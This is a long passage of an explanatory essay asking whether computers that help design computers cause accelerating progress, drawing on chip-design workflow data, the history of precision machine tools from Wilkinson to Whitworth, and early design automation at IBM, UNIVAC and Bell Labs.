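# Computers that help design better computers: the hardware feedback loop and its historical record

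## What it means for computers to help build better computers

Engineers have used computers to design other computers since the late 1950s. Today a design team describes a new processor in code, and programs running on existing processors simulate that code, turn it into circuits, arrange the circuits on silicon and check the result. Once the new processor is on sale, the next team can run its design programs on it. In this hardware feedback loop, better computers help people or programs produce still better computers. Some forecasters treat the loop as a precedent for runaway technological progress, reasoning that computers should improve faster and faster if each generation helps produce the next.

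The record looks like very fast but steady growth, not a runaway, in which each doubling would take less time than the last. The number of transistors on a chip (the tiny switches that do its work) has doubled about every two years, a pattern the industry calls Moore's law. It is named after Gordon Moore, who directed research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor in 1965. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) observed that the most economical number of components on a chip had roughly doubled each year, and he projected a rise from about 50 components to 65,000 by 1975. He based the projection on a line through only five points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, a short history of the forecast. The slower two-year rate used today came later.

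Moore hoped that "design automation procedures" might one day carry a design from logic diagram to physical circuit "without any special engineering". Sixty years later, software does much of that translation, but a new chip still takes years to develop. This raises the questions of why progress has not accelerated out of control if computers design computers, and whether the loop has shortened hardware development at all.

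### One chip, from specification to product

A project begins with people deciding what the chip is for. *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026), a guide to electronic design automation (EDA, the software that designs, checks and lays out chips), describes how planners set targets for speed, power, size and cost based on what competitors may be selling by the time the chip is ready. Managers then decide whether to fund it. Computers first help with the architecture, the division of the chip into processor cores, memories and connections. Engineers simulate many possible arrangements, varying the size of a memory or the width of a connection, and AI search programs now do some of this exploring. The rest of the planning has to wait for people to judge the market and for engineers to finish their previous project.

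The next step is logic design, in which engineers use a hardware description language to write code that specifies what data move where, and what arithmetic happens, at each tick of the chip's clock. A program scans the code for common mistakes. Wong and colleagues estimate that in most large modern designs, only 20 to 30 percent of the code is custom logic from the company's own engineers, and the rest comes from licensed blocks that a supplier has already tested.

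The most visible use of computers is in verification, which means checking that the design meets its specification. A simulator runs the design in software while another program feeds it millions of random but valid inputs and compares each output with a reference model's. Other programs try to prove mathematically that a property holds for every possible input, but they run out of capacity on large blocks. *Intel HPC environment for Silicon Design and Key Learnings* (Nallapa, Austin and colleagues, 2009) reports more than 100,000 simulation jobs per chip each week for several quarters in a row.

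Much of the pace still depends on people, who decide what needs testing, write the tests and work out why one failed. According to Wong and colleagues, most test cases pass quickly, but the last tenth can take weeks of writing tests for obscure situations, such as two parts of the chip writing to the same address at once. Verification takes about half of project time, according to the *2026 Functional Verification Study*, a survey of 604 engineers and managers by Siemens EDA, which makes design software.

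Once the logic is stable, software does most of the detailed work. A synthesis program translates the code into logic gates chosen from a library of tens of thousands of ready-made cells. Placement and routing programs then decide where each cell sits and how the wires between them run. Engineers set the overall floor plan and step in when a signal arrives too late, which can mean revising the logic code. The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors' *Design* (2001), an industry planning document, explains that the underlying problems are too hard to solve exactly, so the programs rely on rules of thumb that give good but imperfect answers. Engineers can therefore use extra computing power to get a better layout instead of finishing sooner.

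Tape-out, when the team sends the finished design to be manufactured, sets off another burst of computing. Light distorts the fine patterns it prints on silicon, so software has to reshape the patterns in advance to compensate. Nallapa and colleagues counted 16,000 to 23,000 of these correction jobs for each complex layer of a chip.

The factory then has to make the chips. Wafers (the silicon discs that carry the chips) pass through thousands of processing steps. Wong and colleagues give 8 to 12 weeks from tape-out to the first chips, and three to four months for a wafer to go through the factory in general. ECIA, a trade association for electronic components, gives a wider range, from 12 weeks to more than six months, with final assembly and test adding four to eight weeks in some cases. Some of this time is spent in queues, so a customer can save several weeks by paying for priority. Most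 of it is spent on chemical processing, heating and handling, which a faster design computer does not speed up.

Engineers then test the first chips. Computing cannot speed up some of these tests, because the chips have to run for a set time. A burn-in test, for example, runs chips hot for 72 to 168 hours to expose early failures, or for up to 1,000 hours if the chips will go into aircraft or cars. If the engineers find a serious fault, the team corrects the design, pays for new masks (the stencils for the printed patterns) and waits for the factory to make the chips again.

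Chip designs now usually need a second attempt. Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a summary by Harry Foster, the company's chief scientist for verification, says that only 5 percent of the chip designers surveyed reported success with their first silicon, down from 14.4 percent in 2024. Foster had earlier put the historical rate at around 30 percent, falling to 24 percent before the 2024 result, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*. The long decline should be interpreted with some caution because Siemens EDA changed how it recruited participants in 2024. This does not affect the latest fall, since the 2024 and 2026 surveys recruited in the same way, but Foster says the survey does not establish a cause. Whatever the cause, the enormous growth in computing for verification has not made first attempts reliable.

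### Necessary, keeping pace, accelerating

People often conflate three claims about the loop. One is that computers are necessary for modern chip design. Another is that they let designers keep pace with growing complexity. The strongest is that they make hardware progress accelerate, with each generation helping the next to take less time to develop, or to bring a larger improvement, than it did itself.

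Nobody seriously disputes that designing modern chips requires computers. In the 1970s, technicians still cut chip patterns out of red film with knives. AMD's MI455X, a processor planned for release in 2026, has 320 billion transistors by Wong and colleagues' count. Even a few billion are far more than a team could handle without automation, according to *Design automation*, a reference article from the engineers' professional association IEEE.

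Sources disagree on whether design productivity (the amount of working circuitry designed per engineer in a given time) has kept up with chip complexity. The Computer History Museum's *1966*, an account of early design software, says that the commercial tools of the 1980s and their successors let it keep up. The 2001 roadmap described a gap, with the number of available transistors growing faster than engineers' ability to make meaningful use of them. Wong and colleagues still see a gap, with complexity rising roughly 50 percent a year and productivity about 20 percent. If those rates are right, the engineering effort for a leading chip grows by a quarter each year and doubles in about three years. The industry has therefore kept building more complex chips partly by spending more labour on each.

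Neither of these claims implies acceleration. Even if designers could not work without computers, improving the computers they already have might help them very little. Acceleration requires that better computers improve design work, and that these gains outpace the rising difficulty of each further improvement, a condition that growth models of the loop define precisely.

### A simple formula for development time

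A rough formula makes the difference easier to see. Let T be development time, the time from the start of a hardware project to a working product. Then

T = H + M + W/S

where H is the time that human work takes, M is the time for manufacture and physical tests, W is the amount of computation that the project requires, and S is the speed of the computers that do it. Only the last term contains S.

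Suppose a chip project needs 18 months of human work, 12 months of manufacture and testing, and 6 months of computation. These numbers are invented.

| Change to the invented project | H | M | W/S | T (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 12 | 6 | 36 |
| Computers ten times faster | 18 | 12 | 0.6 | 30.6 |
| Infinitely fast computers | 18 | 12 | 0 | 30 |
| Computers ten times faster, ten times the computation | 18 | 12 | 6 | 36 |
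| Same computers, ten times the computation | 18 | 12 | 60 | 90 |

A tenfold speedup cuts the schedule by 15 percent, and any further speedup can save only about 18 more days. This is an example of Amdahl's law, the principle that the gain from speeding up one part of a job is limited by that part's share of the total time.

The last two rows matter more for interpreting the historical record. Suppose the next chip needs ten times the computation and the team has computers ten times faster. The project takes 36 months, just as the last one did, so the dates alone would suggest that the faster computers had achieved nothing. But the same chip would have taken 90 months on the old machines. In this example, designers need the faster computers to keep pace, but their projects don't get any shorter.

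The formula is also asymmetric, since doubling the speed of the computers in the original project saves 3 months, while halving it adds 6. Good evidence that slower computers would hurt chip design therefore does not show that faster ones would help it as much. This matters for loop strength (how much the rate of hardware progress changes when the designers' own computers get better or worse) and for a 2008 thought experiment about changing the computers that Intel's engineers use.

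Intel is the best-documented case for judging how realistic it is for W to grow along with S. Intel's *Efficiency through IT Hardware, Software & Process* reports that the company's demand for chip-design computing grew about 34 percent a year over the ten years to 2019, which compounds to nearly nineteenfold. Krishnapura, Achuthan and colleagues (2025) reported in *IT@Intel Data Center Strategy* that Intel's design engineers run more than 308 million computing jobs a week, and expected the company's need for computing capacity to keep growing by at least 30 to 40 percent a year. These figures cover the whole company, so they reflect changes in the number of projects as well as the growing needs of each chip. They also don't separate the tests a chip needs from the extra tests engineers choose to run. Verification has no natural end, so engineers will run more tests when computing is cheaper.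 W is therefore partly a choice, and engineers use some of the speed that could have shortened the schedule to catch more bugs.

A team with thousands of separate simulations can raise S by buying more machines, but a single long job may gain nothing from them. Intel (2024) tested its own processors on its own design work and found that, with the same number of cores, the newest of three generations ran the jobs 1.2 to 1.47 times as fast as the oldest. One analysis of electrical noise took 7 hours 37 minutes on the oldest and 5 hours 10 minutes on the newest. On a newest-generation server with twice as many cores, it still took 5 hours 7 minutes.

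The formula doesn't show that computers can also shrink the other two terms. Better software reduces H when it takes over work that engineers used to do by hand, as synthesis did with choosing logic gates. In the invented project, a tool that cut human work by a third would save six months, as much as infinitely fast computers would. Faster simulations can also reduce H if engineers would otherwise wait for results before trying the next fix. If the 12 months of manufacture and testing included two rounds of six months each, a simulation that caught the fatal bug before tape-out would remove a whole round. The share of a project's time spent running computers is therefore a poor guide to how much computers could shorten it.

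The steps of a real project also overlap and sometimes repeat, so the project's length is not simply the sum of their times. Simulations run while engineers are still writing code, and a failure late in the layout can send them back to the logic. Programmers load the design onto an emulator, a machine built from reprogrammable chips that runs it about a thousand times faster than ordinary simulation software, and can start an operating system on it months before the first chips arrive. Speeding up a step shortens the project only if something else was waiting for that step.

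Sometimes a new chip has to wait for its process technology, the manufacturing methods that determine how small, fast and cheap its transistors can be. According to Wong and colleagues' chronology, chip designers had an early description of Intel's 18A process in September 2022. The production-ready version followed in July 2024, and Intel launched its first 18A processors in January 2026. A team that had finished its layout a year early would still have had to wait for the process to be ready before it could make the chip.

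## Machine tools that make better machine tools, 1770s to 1950s

Machine tools went through a similar loop long before computers existed. These powered machines, such as lathes, planers and milling machines, cut metal parts to shape, including parts for new machine tools. In the 1770s, engineers struggled to bore a steam-engine cylinder that was round to within a fraction of an inch. By 1856, an engineer could demonstrate a machine that detected differences of a millionth of an inch.

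Machine tools normally copy their own errors into the parts they make. A lathe spins a piece of metal while a cutting tool moves along it. If the rails that guide the tool are bent, the tool cuts the same bend into the metal. A second lathe built from such parts would inherit those errors and add its own, so each generation should be less accurate than the last. To build better machine tools, engineers had to find ways to make parts that were more accurate than the machines that made them.

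### Wilkinson's boring mill and the steam engine

In 1765 James Watt had the idea for the most important part of his steam engine, a separate chamber for condensing the steam, but he spent the next ten years failing to build a full-sized engine he could sell. Roe (1916), in *English and American Tool Builders*, blames the tools and workmen of the time. One of Watt's 18-inch cylinders was three-eighths of an inch wider in one direction than in the other, and steam leaked past the piston even when he packed the gap with cork, oiled rags and old hats.

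The boring machines of the time could not make a crooked cylinder straight. In the engineer John Smeaton's 1769 design, the cutter sat at the end of a long bar with no fixed support at that end, so it followed the existing shape of the casting. In 1774, the ironmaster John Wilkinson ran a heavier bar through the cylinder and supported the bar at both ends, so the cutter followed the straight bar instead of the casting. Two years later, Watt's business partner, Matthew Boulton, wrote that a 50-inch cylinder from Wilkinson "does not err the thickness of an old shilling in any part".

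Watt's engine needed this accuracy more than older engines did, but it also used much less fuel. *The Rate of Technological Improvement before and after the 1830s* (Lienhard, 1979) gives an efficiency of 1.08 percent for Smeaton's improved version of the older Newcomen engine in 1775 and 2.24 percent for Watt's engine in 1784. The saving came from Watt's design, which was of little commercial use without a tight cylinder. Wilkinson bought the first engine that Boulton and Watt built at their Soho works and used it to blow the bellows at his ironworks, so a better machine tool had helped to make an engine that helped to make more iron.

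### Getting a better screw out of a worse one

Screws matter in machine tools because they turn rotation into small, controlled movements. In a screw-cutting lathe, gears connect the spinning workpiece to a long lead screw, which moves the cutting tool along the workpiece. If the lead screw has 30 threads per inch and turns once for each turn of the workpiece, the tool cuts 30 threads per inch. If it turns twice for each turn of the workpiece, the tool cuts 15. The lathe copies any error in the lead screw into the new screw. If the lead screw's threads are 1 percent too far apart, the new threads will be too, whatever gears the engineer chooses.

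Henry Maudslay, a London toolmaker, therefore needed a way to make a good first screw without copying one. As Roe describes it, he mounted a smooth cylinder of wood, tin or brass so that it could turn, and pressed a hardened knife against it at a slight angle. The angled edge made the cylinder move lengthwise as it turned, while another tool cut the thread. The distance L that the cylinder moves in one turn is

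L = πd tan θ

where d is its diameter and θ is the angle of the knife. The spacing of the threads therefore depended on a diameter and an angle, and Maudslay could set the angle finely with a large graduated wheel. He made hundreds of screws this way and put the best of them into his first screw-cutting lathe, a few years before 1800. His improved lathe of about 1800 had 28 interchangeable gears, so he could cut many different threads from a single good lead screw.

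A long nut reduces some of the errors that remain. One of Maudslay's finest screws had 50 threads per inch and a 12-inch nut, which gripped 600 threads at once. A long nut settles where the errors of all its threads roughly balance, so one badly placed thread can't shift it as much as it would a short nut. If the errors were random and independent, averaging over 600 threads would reduce their effect by a factor of about 24, the square root of 600. Scott and Forbes, in *Mathematics for modern precision engineering*, list statistical averaging among the established ways to increase precision. However, averaging does not reduce a steady error, such as threads that are all slightly too far apart.

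An engineer can measure a machine's steady errors and build in a correction. Suppose a lead screw with four threads per inch leaves the tool two-thousandths of an inch behind at some point. Turning the nut by about 3 degrees makes up the difference, and a shaped guide along the lathe can turn it by the right amount at each point. The lathe can then cut a more accurate lead screw than its own. *Precision in Machining* (Soons and Yaniv, 1995), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, still recommends error compensation to make machine tools more accurate, although modern machines can apply the correction electronically.

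Lapping removes errors by controlled wear. The engineer coats a close-fitting nut with fine abrasive and runs it back and forth along the screw, so that the high spots rub hardest and wear away first. But the abrasive spreads unevenly and cannot be aimed at one spot. This was a serious problem for flat surfaces, which engineers learned to make another way.

### Making a flat surface without a flat reference

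Machine tools need flat surfaces for their parts to slide on, and engineers need flat surfaces to measure from. An engineer can easily test a metal plate by rubbing it against one that is already flat, but the first flat plate has to be made without one to test against. Fitting two plates to each other does not ensure that they are flat, because a slightly domed plate fits perfectly into a slightly hollow one.

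Three plates solve the problem. Let a, b and c stand for how far each plate bulges in the middle, with a negative number for a hollow. Two plates fit when their bulges add up to zero, so if every pair fits, then

a + b = 0, b + c = 0 and a + c = 0.

The first two equations show that a and c are equal. The third then makes both zero, so b is zero too. The engineer compares the plates in pairs, scrapes down the points where they touch, and repeats this until every pair fits. Three plates with the same slight twist would also fit each other, so the engineer turns one by 90 degrees and compares again to reveal any twist. The process needs no ruler or flat reference.

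James Nasmyth remembered the method from his time in Maudslay's workshop and thought it was already very old. Engineers often credit it instead to Joseph Whitworth, who also worked for Maudslay and became the leading English toolmaker of the mid-nineteenth century. Roe believes Whitworth's own contribution was to finish the plates by scraping instead of grinding. In an 1840 paper, Whitworth argued against grinding because nobody could control where the powder acted.

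Flat surfaces and good screws made better measuring instruments possible. A screw closed the two flat jaws of Maudslay's bench micrometer, and a disc on the screw divided each turn into a hundred parts, which let him measure a thousandth of an inch. An engineer could use such an instrument to find errors in the next machine that had previously been too small to see. Machine tools therefore helped improve later machines by making measurement more precise as well as by cutting parts.

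### How fast accuracy improved

Only a few dated figures for accuracy survive, and they describe different things. Isegoria's blog post *How precision engineers created the modern world* takes the old shilling to mean a tenth of an inch, which is probably too much. A silver shilling of the period weighed about 6 grams and was about an inch across, so it was nearer to 0.05 inches thick. The latest figure comes from the subtitle of Scientific American's April 1944 article *Precision for Every Plant*, which promised "millionth-inch tolerances on the production line".

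| Date | Size in inches | What the figure describes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1775 | 0.375 | How far one of Watt's 18-inch cylinders was out of round | Roe |
| 1776 | 0.05 to 0.1 | Largest error in Wilkinson's 50-inch cylinder | Roe, with the shilling converted |
| By 1831 | 0.001 | Smallest division on Maudslay's micrometer | Roe |
| 1856 | 0.0001 | Accuracy that Whitworth said workshops could easily reach | Roe |
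| 1856 | 0.000001 | Smallest difference that Whitworth's measuring machine detected | Roe |
| 1944 | 0.000001 | Production tolerance in a magazine subtitle | Scientific American |

The manufacturing figures for 1776 and 1856 imply that errors shrank by a factor of 500 to 1,000 in 80 years, halving about every eight or nine years. From 1856 to 1944 they shrank by a factor of 100, halving about every 13 years, so by these figures progress slowed. The magazine probably promised tighter tolerances than manufacturers achieved in 1944, which would make the slowdown greater. Whitworth may also have overstated the precision of 1856, which would make the slowdown smaller.

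The early rate of improvement depends heavily on the size of the workpiece. Wilkinson's error was about one part in 500 to 1,000 of the cylinder's diameter. If Whitworth had in mind parts about an inch across, his figure was one part in 10,000, an improvement of only 10 to 20 times. On that assumption, relative accuracy doubled about every 18 to 24 years.

Measuring instruments may have improved much faster for a time. From Maudslay's micrometer to Whitworth's measuring machine, precision improved by a factor of a thousand in about 25 years. That is a doubling every two and a half years, close to the pace of Moore's law, but it compares an everyday workshop instrument with a demonstration of the most sensitive machine in existence. The pace also didn't last. *Wonders of World Engineering*, an engineering magazine, describes the twentieth-century gauge blocks of the Swedish engineer Carl Edward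 Johansson as accurate to within two parts in a million. Factories could use these blocks as standards, so they are a better guide to practical measurement than Whitworth's demonstration. Ordinary machining was far less precise than either. ETSU's *The Evolution of Machine Tools*, a set of university lecture notes, gives 0.001 inches as the tolerance of a modern lathe.

Lienhard's study makes it possible to compare these rates with those of other technologies. He assumed that the quality Q of a technology multiplies by a constant factor n over an engineer's working life of 30 years:

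Q = Q₀ n^((t − t₀)/30)

where Q₀ is its quality at the starting date t₀. He found that the accuracy of mechanical clocks roughly doubled in each working life from 1400 to 1920 (n = 1.95), and that the efficiency of steam engines grew by a factor of 2.5 in each working life from 1742 to 1850 (n = 2.5). He had no series for machine tools. The figures above give n of about 10 to 13 for the absolute accuracy of machining between 1776 and 1856, but only about 2.4 to 3.1 for accuracy relative to size. The second range is close to his results for other technologies that began before the 1830s.

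Lienhard also found a break around 1832. After that, the later a technology began, the faster it improved. The number of components on an integrated circuit, for example, doubled about once a year between 1959 and 1976. He concluded that technology had begun "to breed more technology". But he also found that each technology kept to its own rate once it was established, which weakens the case for a runaway. The acceleration came from new technologies starting out at faster rates. Trains and cars got faster at the same steady pace before and after the break.

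Lienhard's study uses only 14 series, which he chose, and their units are hard to compare, since the energy of a particle accelerator has far more room to grow than the speed of a train. His trend also implies that devices invented in 1979 would improve five-million-fold every decade, which few if any technologies have done. The steady rate of improvement within each technology is easier to test, and it fits what is known about machine tools better than acceleration does.

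### How solutions spread between industries

Better lathes helped toolmakers build lathes, and they also helped other industries. In his 1963 paper *Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910*, the economist Nathan Rosenberg described how improvements spread between industries. Nineteenth-century factories made products as different as guns, sewing machines and bicycles, but they all had to turn, drill, mill and grind metal. Rosenberg called this technological convergence. Because so many industries used the same few processes, some firms could specialise in making machines for all of them. A toolmaker would solve a problem for one customer and then sell the solution to others.

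The toolmaker Brown & Sharpe developed the universal milling machine of 1862 to cut the spiral grooves in drills for musket production, and it soon proved useful for many other kinds of metalwork. Maudslay's work had earlier spread from one industry to others in the same way. He helped develop the slide-rest, which holds a lathe's cutting tool firmly in place, while making locks for Joseph Bramah. He then built 44 machines that made pulley blocks for the navy, and later made flour mills, coin presses and marine engines.

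This meant toolmakers didn't have to pay for the loop alone. Gunmakers paid for improvements that sewing-machine makers later used, and toolmakers learned from the problems of both. Progress therefore depended on how well knowledge moved between firms. The navy's block machines made interchangeable parts soon after 1800, but according to Roe they had little influence on other British factories for two generations. In 1855 Britain imported gun-making machinery from the United States and called the method American. Thomson's *Understanding Machine Tool Development in the United States* reports that many types of firm, not only specialist toolmakers, invented and sold machine tools between 1820 and 1930.

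### What limited the loop

Skilled labour was an early limit. When Bramah began making locks in the 1780s, he could not find enough workers who could make the parts accurately, so he needed machines. The machines still depended on people like Maudslay, whom Nasmyth admired for filing surfaces so flat that a standard plate showed no error. Much of the knowledge passed from one person to another, and a better lathe could not speed up this training very much. Whitworth, Nasmyth, Richard Roberts and Joseph Clement, four of the most important English toolmakers of the next generation, all worked for Maudslay.

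Measurement set another limit. IEEE's *Precision Engineering* explains that there is no point in specifying a tolerance that nobody can check. Materials also mattered. Machines in the 1770s had mostly wooden frames, which bend and warp, while Whitworth made his much heavier and out of metal. But a one-inch piece of steel expands by about 11 millionths of an inch for each degree Celsius it warms, more than ten times the smallest difference Whitworth's measuring machine could detect. Engineers working at that precision have to control the temperature of the room as well as the quality of the tool.

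Designers sometimes had to work around the lack of a tool. Watt invented a complicated linkage in 1785 to keep his piston rod moving in a straight line, because there were no planers to make flat metal guides. Planers arrived about thirty years later.

Demand may have been the most important limit. Nasmyth thought that a thousandth of an inch was far beyond anything engineering required in Maudslay's time. At least one wooden lathe built in 1800 was still in use in 1879, though its type had hardly changed for centuries. Precision is also expensive. By Soons and Yaniv's figures, the finest machined surfaces cost about 20 times as much as rough ones, so manufacturers have reason to pay for them only where they matter. In his later essay *The Direction of Technological Change*, Rosenberg argued that industrial societies solve only a small fraction of the problems they could solve, because they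 actively pursue only some of them.

The shift in machine-tool innovation from Britain to the United States is good evidence that better tools were not enough to sustain a lead. British workshops had the best machine tools in the world in 1850, but according to Roe, British toolmakers made few radical changes after that, and Americans did most of the new work over the next fifty years. If the quality of a toolmaker's own tools had been the main influence on progress, Britain should have pulled further ahead. Roe was an American writing about an American success, so he may exaggerate, but his explanation is plausible. He says that American manufacturers were short of workers and keen to use machines wherever they could, while British firms stuck to Whitworth's successful methods.

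### How far the analogy with computers goes

Engineers use each generation of machine tools to make the next, just as they use each generation of computers to design the next. Neither modern machine tools nor modern chips would be possible without their predecessors. Both technologies have improved enormously over a long time, but without runaway acceleration. Of the three claims about the loop, the history of machine tools supports the first two, that better tools are necessary and that they help engineers keep up with harder problems. It provides little support for the third, because most of the change came between about 1800 and 1840, and the machines' general principles changed little from then until 1916, when Roe was writing.

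Bresnahan (2019), in *Technological change in ICT*, applies Rosenberg's account to information technology and emphasises the same convergence and shared pool of knowledge. He points out one difference, which is that the main customers in some parts of the computer market are themselves technologists. This might tighten the feedback loop, since these customers are more likely to use better computers to develop technology.

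The biggest difference is that a lathe supplies precision but does none of the design work. The mathematician John von Neumann's theory of self-reproducing machines, from the late 1940s, helps show what is missing. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a book chapter on the history of such machines, his design had a unit that builds, a unit that copies instructions, a unit that controls the other two, and a tape that describes the whole machine. A lathe is at most part of the building unit. The description of the next lathe is in an engineer's head or on paper. Even von Neumann's machine would only copy itself unless something changed the tape.

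In the earlier formula for development time, better machine tools mainly reduce M, the manufacturing time. Computers can also reduce H, the human working time, by taking over parts of the design. The computer loop can therefore accelerate in a way that machine tools never could, and the history of machine tools cannot show how strong that effect is.

Computers also differ from machine tools in how they pass on their flaws. A bad lathe tends to make another bad lathe, and toolmakers had to work against this. A slow computer doesn't tend to produce a slow successor, because it can run the same design program as a fast one and reach the same answer later. Chip designers therefore need enough computing time, rather than anything like the three-plate method, to escape the limits of their old machines.

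### Computers begin to steer machine tools

The two loops met in the 1950s, when engineers began to use computers to guide machine tools. In this method, called numerical control, a list of numbers directs the movements that a machinist used to make by hand. Reynolds (1958) describes the process in *Computer Control of Machine Tools*, a prize-winning student paper. The designer described a part as a series of points where one line or curve met the next, and an operator typed these onto punched tape. A computer read the tape and calculated the path of the cutter, allowing for the cutter's width and wear. It recorded the result on a second tape, which went to a control unit beside the machine.

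The control unit drove one motor for each direction of movement. Sensors measured how far the tool or table had moved, and in one system each sensor pulse represented 0.0002 inches. The control unit could compare the measured distance with its instructions and correct any difference while the machine was running. The machine now took measurements as part of its operation, whereas Whitworth had used separate instruments.

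Demand again determined where the new method was used first. Aircraft makers wanted to cut large, complicated parts from solid metal instead of riveting smaller pieces together, and the US government was paying for much of the equipment. One machine then under construction had a 12-by-24-foot table. Reynolds thought numerical control was still too expensive for most competitive industries but expected nearly all of them to adopt it eventually.

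Soons and Yaniv write that machining had improved only gradually before numerical control, which then accelerated the trend towards faster, more flexible and more precise work. They don't measure the size of the acceleration. The equipment spread slowly, and in 1989, more than thirty years after Reynolds wrote his paper, only 18 percent of turning machines and 11 percent of milling machines in the United States had numerical control.

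## Computers begin to design computers, 1958 to 2000

In 1958, two IBM engineers wrote a program to keep track of changes to the company's own computers. IBM had been tracking changes to its large machines of the 1950s, the 700 series, by hand. Draftsmen drew the circuits, engineers marked later corrections on the prints, and staff recorded the corrections they had installed. The drawings became difficult to keep accurate because electronic designs were more complex than IBM's earlier electromechanical ones and came in more variants.

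*Design Automation in IBM*, a 1981 history by Case, Correia and colleagues, describes Engineering Change Control as the first system application of computers in IBM's development work. Both of the program's creators co-wrote the history. The program stored the current version of each product and started the process of installing changes in machines already in use. It did no design work itself, but it showed that the previous generation of computers could help with the current one, and IBM soon set up a group to automate much more of the development process.

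### Three generations of design systems at IBM

IBM's first full design system was for computers built from individual transistors on small standard cards. Engineers entered their logic diagrams into a data file, and programs checked the file against a set of rules. A wiring program then listed the pins to be connected, calculated the wires needed, and produced instructions for a machine that attached about 800 wires to each back panel. If the engineers later changed the design, the program worked out the smallest set of wires to add and remove. Programmers needed several years to make the system's diagrams look as good as a draftsman's.

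The system also changed how engineers worked. The data file replaced the drawings as the design, and the drawings became printouts of it. The program could not match two slightly different spellings of the same wire's name, as a person could. Engineers also had to settle details early that they used to leave until late in the project.

IBM built a new design system for each of its next two generations of circuits:

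| Circuit technology | Typical large processor | Logic circuits in it | IBM computers that ran the design system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors on standard cards | 7094 II | 9,000 | 704 and 705 |
| Small modules on printed boards | 3033 | 90,000 | 7094 and System/360 |
| Chips with hundreds of circuits each | 3081 | 460,000 | System/370 |

IBM used programs running on the older 704 and 705 to develop the 7094's generation of machines, and the 7094 then ran the design system for the next generation.

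Faster computers were not enough to produce the next design system. The first system had so little memory that programmers wrote the details of particular cards and panels directly into the code, so new circuits required new programs. Case and colleagues recall that programmers sometimes had to predict how well a wiring method would work before they had written it. In the earlier formula for development time, this counts as human work, and people had to repeat it for each generation.

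By 1981, IBM's programs could place and wire the circuits on a chip in one to two hours on a large System/370 mainframe. They completed at least 96 percent of the connections on more than 90 percent of chips, and engineers made the remaining connections at a screen. Case and colleagues thought that for the densest chips, the quality of these programs determined how much of the available density designers could use. Computers had therefore become necessary for IBM's most advanced designs within about twenty years.

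### UNIVAC, Bell Labs and Fairchild

The computer maker Remington Rand Univac did this before IBM. In *A Progress Report on Computer Applications in Computer Design*, Kisch and Seymour Cray, who later became famous for designing supercomputers, described a system there that was more ambitious than IBM's. The online computer science bibliography dblp lists the paper under a 1956 conference. Cray and Kisch wrote that the idea of using computers to design computers had already been popular for several years. IBM's own laboratories also had some checking programs in the mid-1950s, so 1958 is the start of IBM's organised effort, not of the loop itself.

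The Univac engineers wrote an equation for each building block of a new computer. A typical design needed several hundred to several thousand equations, which took weeks or months to write. Cray and Kisch had made no serious attempt to automate this step. An existing computer, the Univac 1103, then checked the equations to make sure, for example, that no block had more than four "or" inputs and that the signals making up each input arrived at the same time. These checks would have taken several weeks by hand, but the 1103 usually finished them in several hours.

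Next, the engineers tested the design as if they had already built the machine. They drew its control panel on paper and marked the buttons they wanted to press. The 1103 solved all the equations for each tick of the clock and printed a picture of the panel, with a 1 for each lit light and a 0 for each unlit one. Once the design worked, the 1103 assigned the building blocks to cabinets and printed several hundred pages of wiring instructions in a few hours.

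Cray and Kisch wrote that the time saved made it practical to work out several complete designs and compare their parts and speed. This is an early example of engineers using the extra computing power to look for a better machine. Cray and Kisch did not report that their projects finished sooner.

The programs moved to newer UNIVAC computers as these became available, including the 1103A, the 1206 and the 1108, according to *Evolution of Mechanized Design, Automated Design, Computer-Aided Design*, a collection of former employees' memories (Vraa, 2009). In about 1966, engineers working on a computer for the Nike-X anti-missile system used that computer to simulate faults in its own multiplication circuits. Computing time was hard to get because the only 1108 in Vraa's division belonged to the financial controller, whose work had priority. A pen plotter took more than half an hour to draw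 a logic diagram. Engineers later drew the diagrams on a small screen and photographed them, which took about 15 seconds plus the time to develop the film.

The largest early savings in time came from Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T. Pat Pistilli, an engineer there, developed a design system called BLADES for a huge anti-missile computer. Each of the computer's boards measured 33 by 24 inches and carried many small modules of three or four transistors. BLADES, which ran on an IBM 704, chose positions for the modules and planned the wires between them.

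McLellan's interview-based article *Pat Pistilli* (2017) reports that designing a board took four or five months before BLADES and about one month afterwards. Wiring the board by hand took another month. Pistilli later built a controller that let BLADES run an automatic wiring machine, which reduced the wiring time to a day or two. EEJournal's *A Brief and Personal History of EDA, Part 1* reports that design time fell from six months to one, but it lists McLellan's article among its sources, so the two accounts are not independent.

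If these memories are roughly right, the time to design and wire a board fell from between five and seven months to little more than one. This is good evidence that computers shortened part of hardware development. But the comparison is between working without a computer and working with a 704, which was already an old design, so it doesn't show how much more time a better computer would have saved.

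People also slowed the change. Designers at Bell Labs worried that the system would restrict their creativity, and manufacturing staff feared for their jobs. Vraa recalls that some UNIVAC employees sabotaged the automated design work for the same reason.

Most companies then wrote their own design programs and had few ways to compare them, so Pistilli and a friend at IBM, Joe Behar, organised the first workshop on design automation. dblp's *1st DAC 1964* places the event in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on 6 and 7 May 1964, although McLellan puts it in Atlantic City. More than 130 people attended, according to EEJournal. They heard papers on placing components, analysing circuits and designing printed boards, and one by Ivan Sutherland on Sketchpad, his program for drawing on a computer screen. The workshop grew into the annual Design Automation Conference, which became the industry's main meeting,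 as DAC's *A Tribute to Pat Pistilli* describes.

Methods also spread when engineers changed jobs. By 1966, James Koford and his colleagues at IBM were drawing small circuit modules on screens, checking them by computer and automatically turning them into mask patterns. Koford then moved to Fairchild, where he helped apply the same process to integrated circuits, which have all their components on one piece of silicon. The Computer History Museum's *Computer Aided Design Tools Developed for ICs* credits the Fairchild group with a logic simulator called FAIRSIM, programs that generated tests, and placement and routing software that later tools built on.

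### Why simulation replaced prototypes

Engineers in the early 1960s could check a new computer's design by building a prototype. If it gave a wrong answer, they could measure its internal signals, find the mistake and move a wire. *Models and Data Structures for Digital Logic Simulation* (Smith, 1966), a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed simulating logic in enough detail to catch timing errors. Engineers at the time found these errors by checking manually or by debugging prototypes.

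Chips with hundreds of circuits made prototypes much less useful. An engineer cannot add a wire to a finished chip or repair it economically, so each correction requires a new chip. Production testers cannot reach the circuits inside either, and have to test them through the connectors at the edge.

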